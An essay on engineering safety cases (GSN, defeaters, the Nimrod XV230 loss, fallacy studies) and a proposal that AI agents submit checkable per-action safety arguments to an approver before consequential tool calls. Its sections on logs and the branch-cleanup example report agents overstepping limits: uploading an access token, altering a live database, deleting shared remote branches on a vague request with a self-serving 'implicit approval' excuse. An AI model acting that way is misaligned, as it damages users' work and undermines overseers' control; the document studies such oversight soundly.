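# Machine-checkable safety arguments for single actions by AI agents

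## Safety cases and the idea of arguing for a single action

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and regulators read them when deciding whether the system may operate. A safety case usually covers a whole system over months or years, but the same form might also work for a single action. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools as well as producing text. Before taking a consequential action, such as deleting files or making a payment, an agent could write a short safety case for that action and have a program check it.

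### What goes into a safety case, and who reads it

Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" when the property at stake may be something other than safety, such as security or reliability. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by a body of evidence, that something will work as intended in a specified use and environment. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues divide a safety case into requirements, argument and evidence, and insist that the last two need each other. Readers need the argument to understand why the test reports show that a system is safe, and they need the reports to have a reason to believe the argument.

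Older methods of assurance mostly left out the argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives the example of airliner software, whose developers follow a guideline called DO-178C. It lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. The committee that chose them presumably had reasons, and the safety record of airliners suggests they were good ones, but a developer with a new kind of system cannot inspect those reasons.

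Safety cases developed mainly in British industry, largely in response to accidents. By Rushby's account, nuclear operators began writing them after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two chemical accidents followed. One at the Flixborough plant killed 28 people in 1974, and another released a large amount of dioxin at Seveso in Italy. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade of their adoption reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. Rushby does not compare this with an industry that kept the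 older rules, so it is hard to know how much of the fall safety cases caused.

The duty to write a safety case varies by industry. The US Food and Drug Administration requires one from manufacturers who submit infusion pumps for clearance. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the duty also applies to suppliers of automotive systems, under the standard ISO 26262, and to European air traffic management. Airliner software remains an exception, since DO-178C (2011) mentions an assurance case only as one way to justify an alternative method.

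The document's contents also vary, but Rushby lists the usual topics. The writers describe the system, its surroundings, and the management arrangements that keep it safe. They show that they have identified the risks, controlled them to an acceptable level, and met the relevant laws and standards. Someone independent then vouches that the evidence is enough.

The developer or operator writes the case, and regulators, certification authorities or independent assessors review it. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance, reviewers first establish what the argument is and check its form, looking for circular reasoning and unsupported claims and asking whether the author has explained enough to follow. They then look for reasons the argument might fail, and audit the evidence to see that each item exists and bears on its claim. The working group thinks software could do some of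 the checks of form. The later steps require domain knowledge, and this division of labour will matter a good deal once a machine writes the case.

Rushby's main reservation is that a custom-built safety case may have no readers beyond its developers and the officials who must approve it. People who have spent months working towards the conclusion that a system is safe tend to notice what confirms it.

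### Writing the argument down

Until the 1990s, most safety cases were long prose documents. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who studied industrial examples in 1995, reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to find the argument. They often found a convincing one, but "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader" (quoted by Rushby).

A research group at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) after first trying to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument directly to industrial safety cases. According to the university, industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with a software engineering method that breaks high-level goals into smaller ones. Companies including Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace tried the notation. Tim Kelly published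 a step-by-step method for it in 1998, and users from industry and universities later spent four years agreeing on a common definition, which appeared as Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). The university also cites an estimate by Adelard, which sells safety-case software, that 75% of UK military aircraft have a safety case in GSN. The university and Adelard both had an interest in a high number, but nobody seems to dispute that GSN is the most common notation in the field.

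A GSN argument is a diagram built from six core types of element. The examples here follow those in the standard. A fault tree charts the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident.

| Element | Shape | What the author writes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, as a full sentence | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argument by elimination of all hazards |
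| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Box with rounded sides | Information that fixes the scope of a goal or strategy | The list of identified hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | All credible hazards are on the list |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or a strategy | An industry standard permits this approach |

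Two kinds of arrow join the elements. "SupportedBy" runs from a goal down to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it, and "InContextOf" runs sideways to contexts, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can end up supporting itself. An author who draws goals G2 and G3 beneath G1 is asserting that G2 and G3 together are enough to establish G1. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not developed yet.

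None of this makes the argument a good one, because GSN only documents what an author asserts, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group states. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows whenever its premises hold, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A diagram can have every arrow in place and still be unsound because it rests on a false test report. Weaver and colleagues concede that for most real systems nobody can prove even validity, because the evidence makes the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Logicians call such reasoning inductive, as opposed to deductive reasoning, where true premises guarantee the conclusion.

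The other common notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard. A CAE claim corresponds to a GSN goal, a CAE argument to a strategy, and CAE evidence to a solution. CAE arrows point up from the evidence to the claims, the reverse of GSN. A more substantial difference is that CAE users tend to explain at length in the argument node why a step holds, while GSN users rely more on the shape of the diagram. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) builds on CAE and distinguishes claims from evidence, a distinction GSN users sometimes blur. A claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence describes an observation or experiment, or points to one, and a person has to judge whether the observation establishes the claim.

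Bloomfield and Rushby also want the steps between claims to be deductive wherever possible. Suppose an author argues that a test process is sound because the test procedure is sound, the method of judging results is sound, and the team tested the actual software. That follows only if nothing else could make the process unsound. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the author state this condition as a "side claim" and support it with its own evidence. An author who cannot yet do so keeps the side claim in the argument, unsupported, to mark the gap.

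GSN had no way to show disagreement until version 3 of the standard added one in 2021. A reviewer can now draw a goal or a solution as a challenge, with a dashed arrow to any element or link in the diagram, and mark the target with a cross if the challenge succeeds. Someone else can challenge that challenge, and if they succeed, the original target regains its standing. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, connects the addition with Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases after the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. The group leaves it to expert judgement to decide how a successful challenge affects the rest of the diagram. A program has no such judgement, so it would need explicit rules for computing a verdict.

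A program can at least read a GSN argument, because the argument can be stored as data instead of drawn as a diagram. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for an open-source GSN tool, shows an argument written as a plain text file, in which each element has an entry naming what supports it and, where needed, a line marking it as defeated. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) offers a version of the 2021 standard as a formal vocabulary for software. With the argument in a form like these, a program can easily check that every claim has something listed as support.

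### Defeaters

Safety engineers call a stated doubt of this kind a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. In its example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that wind shear or turbulence may occur higher up. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, arguing that reviewers should search an argument for ways it could be wrong as systematically as engineers search a design for ways it could cause harm.

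A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. If a safety case claims that a certain failure has never occurred, an incident report describing that failure rebuts the claim. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the support to the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of someone who concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour. If the road turns out to be private, the speed no longer supports that conclusion, even though the speed was right and nothing has shown that the driver is within the law.

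Many writers add undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* gives the example of a set of tests described as a random sample of normal operation. If nobody is satisfied with how the engineers picked the tests, the description loses credibility, and so does everything that depends on it. In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken arrives at the same three kinds of defeater from formal logic, since an opponent can attack an argument's conclusion, its inference or one of its premises.

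These terms are not used consistently. Bloomfield and Rushby count weak evidence as a form of undercutting, so they have only two kinds of defeater. The 2021 standard uses "rebut" and "undercut" in two incompatible ways. In its guidance for reviewers they have the meanings just given, but in its guidance on the challenge notation a goal always "rebuts" and a solution always "undercuts", whatever the target. According to a footnote, the next version will resolve this mismatch. For a program, sorting defeaters by target is surely better, because a successful rebuttal shows that the claim is false, whereas after a successful undercut the claim may still be true but this argument no longer settles it. The right verdict in that case is "unsupported", a third option besides true and false.

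Defeaters are also worth keeping after someone has answered them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0 (2024)* treats each one as the start of a small subcase that confirms or refutes the doubt and stays on file for later reviewers. But Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that teams record defeaters inconsistently, often without the reasoning behind them. They derived 16 things a record should contain, including who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned and how the team resolved it.

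### The proposal

Ordinarily, when an agent issues a tool call, a request to run one operation such as deleting a file or sending a payment, the operation simply runs. Under the proposal, an agent about to do something consequential submits the tool call with a per-action argument, which is a small safety case for why this one call is acceptable. The argument has a top claim, subclaims, a piece of evidence for each subclaim, and any defeaters the agent has found, with its answers to them. The call and the argument go to an approver, which may be a person, another model, or a checker, meaning a program that applies fixed rules and returns a verdict. The call runs only if the approver accepts. Instead of accepting or refusing, the approver can ask for more, and the agent then has to find better evidence or answer an objection before it can try again.

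As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a system that does all of this. The engineering literature on safety cases is about human authors who have months to argue that a whole system is safe, so its lessons apply only partly to an AI agent arguing for a single action.

A system-level safety case for the same kind of software has to cover much more than a case for a single action. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions (2026)* contains a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The top claim is that the agent, including any updates over the next three months, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm in that period. Anyone defending that claim has to reason about thousands of actions nobody has specified yet, some of them by versions of the agent that do not exist. The paper presents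 the safety case as far from finished, arguing only that a full case could be made once the controls and the evidence are in place.

A claim about one deletion is easier to assess than a claim about a whole system. The target and timing are known, and many of the relevant facts are in a database that can be queried. But the review has to finish in seconds or minutes, and the agent whose judgement is in doubt writes the argument. Even if each action is acceptable on its own, the agent's total risk may not be. If an agent took a thousand consequential actions in three months and their risks simply added, keeping the total risk to 1 in 10,000 would mean an average risk of about 1 in 10 million per action. A short argument about a single tool call is unlikely to establish a risk that low, which is one reason to treat per-action arguments as a supplement to the system-level case.

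Designers can also choose how much of the argument the agent writes. The 2021 GSN standard includes templates, in which people fix the structure of an argument once and a table supplies the details for each use. A company could have specialists write and review a template for "delete branches from a shared repository", and the agent would fill in the names and the evidence. Rushby recommends something similar for ordinary safety cases, arguing that a template many people have scrutinised is more trustworthy than a custom argument few will read. The drawback is that agents are most useful on tasks nobody has written a template for.

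### Logs, permission rules and explanations

A per-action safety argument is made before the action and gives a reason why the action is acceptable. People new to the proposal most often liken it to a log, but a log entry is written after the event and records only that something happened. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of incidents involving its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions several entries, including one about an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another about an agent that attempted to change the structure of a live database. Such records help engineers design better controls, and they can serve as evidence in a per-action argument.

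A permission rule operates before the action, but it covers a whole class of actions in advance. Claude Code lets its agent read and search files without approval, and users can add their own rules, such as always allowing code formatters to run. A rule gives the same answer every time a command matches, so a rule allowing branch deletion would allow it whether or not the current user had asked for it. Rules are still the right tool for routine work. Anthropic found that users who must approve each action by hand accept 93% of requests and gradually stop reading them, and a system that required an argument for every file search would presumably have the same problem. A sensible arrangement would use rules to decide which actions need an argument.

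The proposal is most easily confused with a free-text explanation, which agents produce readily. Anthropic gives an example of the kind that concerns it: "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". This does not identify the message that contained the approval or separate what the user said from what the agent inferred, so a reader who disagrees has nothing specific to challenge. Reviewers of prose safety cases had a similar problem before GSN. The improvement comes from the rule that a claim must have evidence beneath it, which lets the approver ask for the earlier message and check whether it exists. Drawing the sentence in a box without that evidence would not help. Whether an approver should read the agent's own account at all is a separate dispute, and Anthropic's action classifier, for example, is not given that account.

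### An example: "clean up old branches"

One of Anthropic's incidents is a useful test case. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code. A local branch is stored on one person's machine, while a remote branch is stored on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on it. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic now treats this as something to block, because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

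Suppose the agent had submitted an argument with the command. In the version below, the request, the proposed deletion and the doubt about local branches come from Anthropic. Everything else is invented for illustration, including the number of branches, the node names and the details of the evidence.

| Node | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Top claim | Deleting these 14 remote branches is acceptable. |
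| C1 | Subclaim of C0 | The user asked for it. |
| C2 | Subclaim of C0 | Each branch is merged. |
| C3 | Subclaim of C0 | Nobody else is using them. |
| E1 | Evidence for C1 | The user's message in the session record: "clean up old branches" |
| E2 | Evidence for C2 | The output of a Git command that lists the remote branches already merged into the main line |
| E3 | Evidence for C3 | The server's activity record, with no new work on any of the 14 branches in the past 90 days |
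| D1 | Defeater against C1 | The user meant local branches only. |

In GSN, C0 to C3 would be goals and E1 to E3 solutions. A context element beside C0 would name the repository and the 14 branches to define "these". D1 would be another goal, with a dashed arrow to C1. In CAE, an argument node would join the three subclaims to C0. An author who followed Bloomfield and Rushby would also add a side claim at that node, stating that no other condition affects whether the deletion is acceptable.

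D1 is a rebutting defeater. If the user meant local branches only, then the user did not ask for this deletion, and C1 is false. E1 still holds, since the user did type those words. A more cautious reviewer might say only that it is unclear from the words which branches the user meant. That weaker doubt would undercut the step from E1 to C1 without showing that C1 is false.

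## How safety cases have failed in practice

The argument for deleting the branches is only useful if somebody thinks of the doubt about local branches. Authors can miss such a doubt even with years to look for it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, is the best-documented example. It was complete by 2005, and one of the aircraft caught fire in mid-air the following year.

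### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, in support of NATO and Afghan troops. It had just refuelled in mid-air. The crew received a fire warning from the bomb bay and, almost at the same moment, a smoke warning from another compartment. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) puts these warnings within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, while Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts them eleven minutes after it. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute of the warnings. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield, but a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode about six minutes after the first warning. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had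 no automatic fire suppression.

The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment on the right-hand side, and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. Manufacturers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling system to it in about 1979, and installing permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

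It is quite possible that no component failed. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government created after the Review, explains that the duct and the valve from which the fuel probably escaped were working as designed. Maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency were also correct. The fault lay in the design. Safety cases ought to be most useful for faults of this kind, because the people who write one are supposed to ask what could go wrong even if every part works.

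### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

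According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with work on them unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, the only entry was a vague recommendation that somebody do further work.

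At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". A program that checked for open hazards would have flagged H73 at the handover, but would have passed it once the team entered that rating.

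QinetiQ's job was to catch mistakes like these, but it did not check that BAE Systems had rated the risks appropriately, or that the reports contained evidence for the measures meant to control them. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions, and it signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The safety case had an author, a customer and an independent reviewer, but none of them had examined the argument properly.

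The safety case also contained plain errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority's account includes these four:

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
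| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006. |

The people who flew and maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of this. But hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, knew that the safety case existed, and the full text was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. The safety case omitted the most likely source of the fuel. Crews knew from experience that fuel could escape through the valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep in through joints further aft, but nobody had listed this as a hazard for the compartment. The hot duct on another Nimrod ruptured in November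 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, but this did not lead to a proper assessment either.

Haddon-Cave argues that the safety case failed because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, so they treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The flying record was evidence of safety, but much of it came from different conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment had been fitted for only about half of those 30 years, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

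He also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the accident. No one can test that, but it is plausible, because the RAF already had much of the missing information.

### Haddon-Cave's wider complaints

The Review lists twelve complaints about military safety cases in general, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats them for an audience from the nuclear industry. Several are about the documents themselves, which were too long, used obscure language, and cost too much for the risks they covered. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they consisted largely of design paperwork from decades earlier, and they described each aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and deterioration.

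He was just as critical of the way people produced and used safety cases. Project teams routinely outsourced the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and operators and maintainers had little or no say. The consultants often wrote only to satisfy a requirement, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. They argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Auditors paid more attention to whether teams had followed the process than to whether the argument was good. Once complete, a safety case usually went unused.

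Some of these problems came from commercial incentives that an AI agent would not have. Haddon-Cave thought consultants padded their reports partly to justify their invoices. But an agent can produce fifty pages as easily as one, and the approver would still have to read them.

Little of this was new in 2009. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector had testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Tim Kelly, who had done much to develop GSN, described seven traps in his 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave recommended to everyone who produces safety cases. One trap is the "apologetic" safety case, begun after the design is final. By then a redesign is too expensive, so its writers explain why each shortcoming is acceptable. Another is a claim such as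 "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" supported only by a reference to the hazard log. The diagram looks complete, but entries in the log may not support the claim. Kelly also warned that elaborate diagrams easily dazzle people, and that organisations train people to write safety cases but forget to train people to criticise them.

In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short and written in-house with help from front-line staff. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In a December 2009 statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name does not seem to have caught on, since the regulator's manual still has "safety cases" in its title. The Military Aviation Authority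 reports that safety cases were still too often just stores of evidence, with no argument linking the evidence to the claims.

### Fallacies in three industrial safety cases

The Nimrod is one extreme case, and inquiries study only the safety cases that come before a disaster. In 2006 Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and NASA, looked for bad reasoning in safety cases that had not been selected because of an accident. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. One concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, and another a proposal to run all of that airspace as a single system. The third was for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, and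 its claim was that the store would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

Two members of the group read each argument separately and noted every step that looked faulty and why. They then compared notes and agreed on which were fallacies. For the two airspace cases, they read only the parts in GSN, nine pages of one and two pages of the other. The Opalinus Clay case was 22 pages of bulleted prose.

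| Kind of fallacy | Vertical separation | Opalinus Clay | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Composition | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
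| All kinds | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means supporting a claim with statements that have no bearing on it. The vertical-separation case includes the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid, with four statements supporting it. Only one concerns validity. The other three are that the team had specified various parts of the training, which it could have done in great detail even if the training was bad. In GSN, all four statements would look equally good because each is a properly drawn goal beneath the claim.

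In a typical omission, the Opalinus Clay case claimed to have treated uncertainties in a pessimistic or conservative way but gave no evidence of it. The whole-airspace case made the mistake of composition, which is assuming that a whole has a property because each of its parts does. It argued that the airspace would be safe because each region would be safe, and did not consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next region. An argument could also use ambiguous language, for example by taking "old" in "clean up old branches" to mean "merged" in one place and "inactive" in another.

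The total of 45 overstates the number of separate mistakes, which is nearer 31, because 15 of the 16 cases of wrong reasons were the same inference repeated. By subtraction from the published totals, the two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times, but they also disagreed about ambiguous language in the vertical-separation case, where each found two examples and none matched. The airspace cases were preliminary, and the surrounding text may have filled some of the gaps in their diagrams. The most convincing of the three arguments was in prose, but three examples are too few to count against GSN.

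To help reviewers, Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, starting from five general lists by philosophers and other writers. One is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that there are no further hazards because nobody has found any. The argument is reasonable if somebody has searched thoroughly, in which case the author should cite the search.

The fallacies they left off the list matter more for an AI agent. They assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, so they dropped the fallacies that depend on it. That may be fair for engineers who answer to a regulator, but it is not a safe assumption about an agent whose judgement is in doubt. They also dropped wishful thinking, because an author is very unlikely to write it as a step in the argument. They were probably right about that, but a reviewer who relies on the list will miss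 it. People's belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway determined how they worked on its safety case, and the belief did not have to appear there as a claim.

### Does arguing for safety encourage bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is flawed. She advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were urging the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. After studying the subject, she argued against adopting them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

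Leveson's main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. In a message to a system safety mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that this bias had produced incorrect safety cases, including most of the published ones she had seen. According to the same discussion, she thinks review does not solve the problem because reviewers have the same bias as authors. She would rather have regulators set detailed rules based on what has worked in the past. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she also uses the Nimrod aircraft as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe.

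The objection applies fairly strongly to per-action arguments, because an agent normally chooses the action first and writes the argument afterwards, as in Kelly's apologetic safety case. In the branch example, the top claim is that the deletion is acceptable, and every node except the defeater is meant to support it. Haddon-Cave had a similar worry about GSN, which starts from the goal the author wants to reach. He endorsed advice from York to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to say where the controls are still inadequate.

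Leveson's alternative, following a required process, is less convincing because most safety processes include judgements that confirmation bias can affect, such as how likely a leak is. In a follow-up message, she argued that a required process is not subject to this bias because nobody has to choose which information to give the regulator. That is true of a fixed test with a fixed pass mark. But the Nimrod team also had a process, which required a rating for every hazard, and the bias affected the ratings.

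She also claimed that some industries with safety cases, offshore oil among them, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, objects in a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that she gives no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. Wilkinson had worked for the UK's offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001 and had then been the main architect of its Australian equivalent. He is right about the missing source, but his own data cannot show whether safety case rules made accidents more or less common, because by his account the data start in the late 1990s and the rules came in during the early 1990s.

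Wilkinson accepts the point about confirmation bias but argues that a competent regulator must challenge every safety case rigorously, which he thinks Leveson gives too little attention. He adds that fixed rules still leave the problem of proving safety, since a regulator who sets them is in effect promising that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also considers the Nimrod a poor test of the method because its safety case was so badly run. This seems a fair defence of safety cases done well, but there is no reliable way to tell in advance which ones those are.

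Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of the University of York, where researchers developed GSN, accept some of the criticisms. In *Safety Cases*, written in 2020, they dismiss others, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. But they call the risk of confirmation bias credible, and they say the evidence that safety cases are worth having is weak.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

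People on both sides quote figures from the North Sea. Rushby mentions a 75% fall in reportable accidents, and *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) asserts that the major accidents which used to recur there have stopped since safety cases became compulsory. But the campaigning magazine *Hazards* reported UK regulator figures showing that major and significant oil and gas leaks rose from 61 to 85 in a single year. The head of the regulator's offshore division called such leaks a key indicator of how well companies manage the risk of a major accident.

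These figures are all weak evidence. One bad year nearly two decades into a regime could be due to chance or ageing equipment. Wilkinson warns that ordinary injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, so a fall in reportable accidents may not mean that another Piper Alpha is less likely.

Counting major accidents shows little about whether safety cases work, because such accidents are rare. Suppose they happened at random, once every ten years on average, and safety cases made no difference. The chance of a decade without one would still be e⁻¹, or about 37%. It would take 30 years without one for the chance to fall to 5%, and over 30 years companies also change their equipment, staff and working methods. To credit safety cases with the improvement, somebody would have to rule out all of those changes as the cause.

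Other research relies mostly on what people say. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits of the UK rules. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinion was mixed on whether they improve safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the money. Habli and colleagues name a 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill as the main work on effectiveness, but it also relies on existing literature and interviews. They regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

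A proper experiment would be difficult because companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data, and no manager will pay for two complete safety programmes for the same aircraft just to compare them. Habli and colleagues sketch a study of airborne software that would compare a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires by counting software-related safety events over five years. The result would depend on the system, and they suggest that a clearer argument might make almost no difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but a large difference for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Too much formality might do harm if it hid uncertainties that are hard to formalise or made it harder for people to talk to each other.

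Safety cases may work mainly because writing one forces engineers to understand their system better. If so, some of the benefit could disappear when software produces the argument. An agent might still choose better actions because it has to look for evidence first, but evidence about human engineers cannot establish that. The effect is much easier to test in agents than in engineers, because a researcher can give an agent the same thousand tasks in a simulated environment, with and without the requirement to write an argument, and count the harmful actions.

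### Five kinds of failure

Known failures of safety cases fall into five kinds. A missing hazard, irrelevant or stale evidence, and an invalid step are faults in the argument that a careful reviewer with access to the facts could find. Fixing the conclusion in advance and reviewing the case in name only are faults in how people worked, and a tidy argument can hide both. The table gives an example of each kind and an invented counterpart from the deletion of the 14 branches.

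| Failure | Example from the record | Counterpart in the branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | Nobody listed fuel overflowing from the valve and seeping into the compartment. | The agent never considers that an automated release process may still use one of the branches. |
| Irrelevant or stale evidence | The Nimrod's authors relied on insulation that had since deteriorated. | The server's activity record is three days old, and a colleague added work this morning. |
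| Invalid step | Each region of airspace is safe, so the whole airspace is safe. | Every branch has a copy elsewhere, so deleting all 14 loses nothing, although some of the copies are among the 14. |
| Conclusion fixed in advance | Everyone assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". | The agent decides on the deletion, then looks only for evidence in favour of it. |
| Review in name only | QinetiQ signed off reports that it had not read. | The approver sees that every claim has something beneath it and accepts without opening the evidence. |

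## How a program decides whether an argument stands

A program can always check that every claim in an argument has something beneath it, but an approver who accepts the argument on that basis has checked only its structure. Arguments also contain gaps and unanswered doubts, so the program needs rules for weighing these along with the structure to reach a verdict. The GSN standard leaves that step to expert judgement. Assurance 2.0 has rules for it, which Bloomfield, Rushby and their colleague Kate Netkachova set out in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*. They wrote it for Clarissa, a research project that extends ASCE, Adelard's software for writing safety cases.

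### The rules for each part of an argument

The program marks every claim true, false or unsupported. It starts at the bottom of the argument and works up to the top claim, one block at a time. A block consists of a parent claim, whatever the author has put directly beneath it, and a side claim if the step depends on a condition. Decomposition blocks split a claim into parts, concretion blocks make a vague claim precise, substitution blocks replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, and calculation blocks compute a value from other values. Evidence incorporation blocks connect a claim to an item of evidence.

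| Part of the argument | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| Assumption that the author has marked and justified | True |
| Claim that rests on a separate argument | The verdict of that argument's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
| Claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, unsupported if the evidence is weak |
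| Any other claim with subclaims | True if all its subclaims and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
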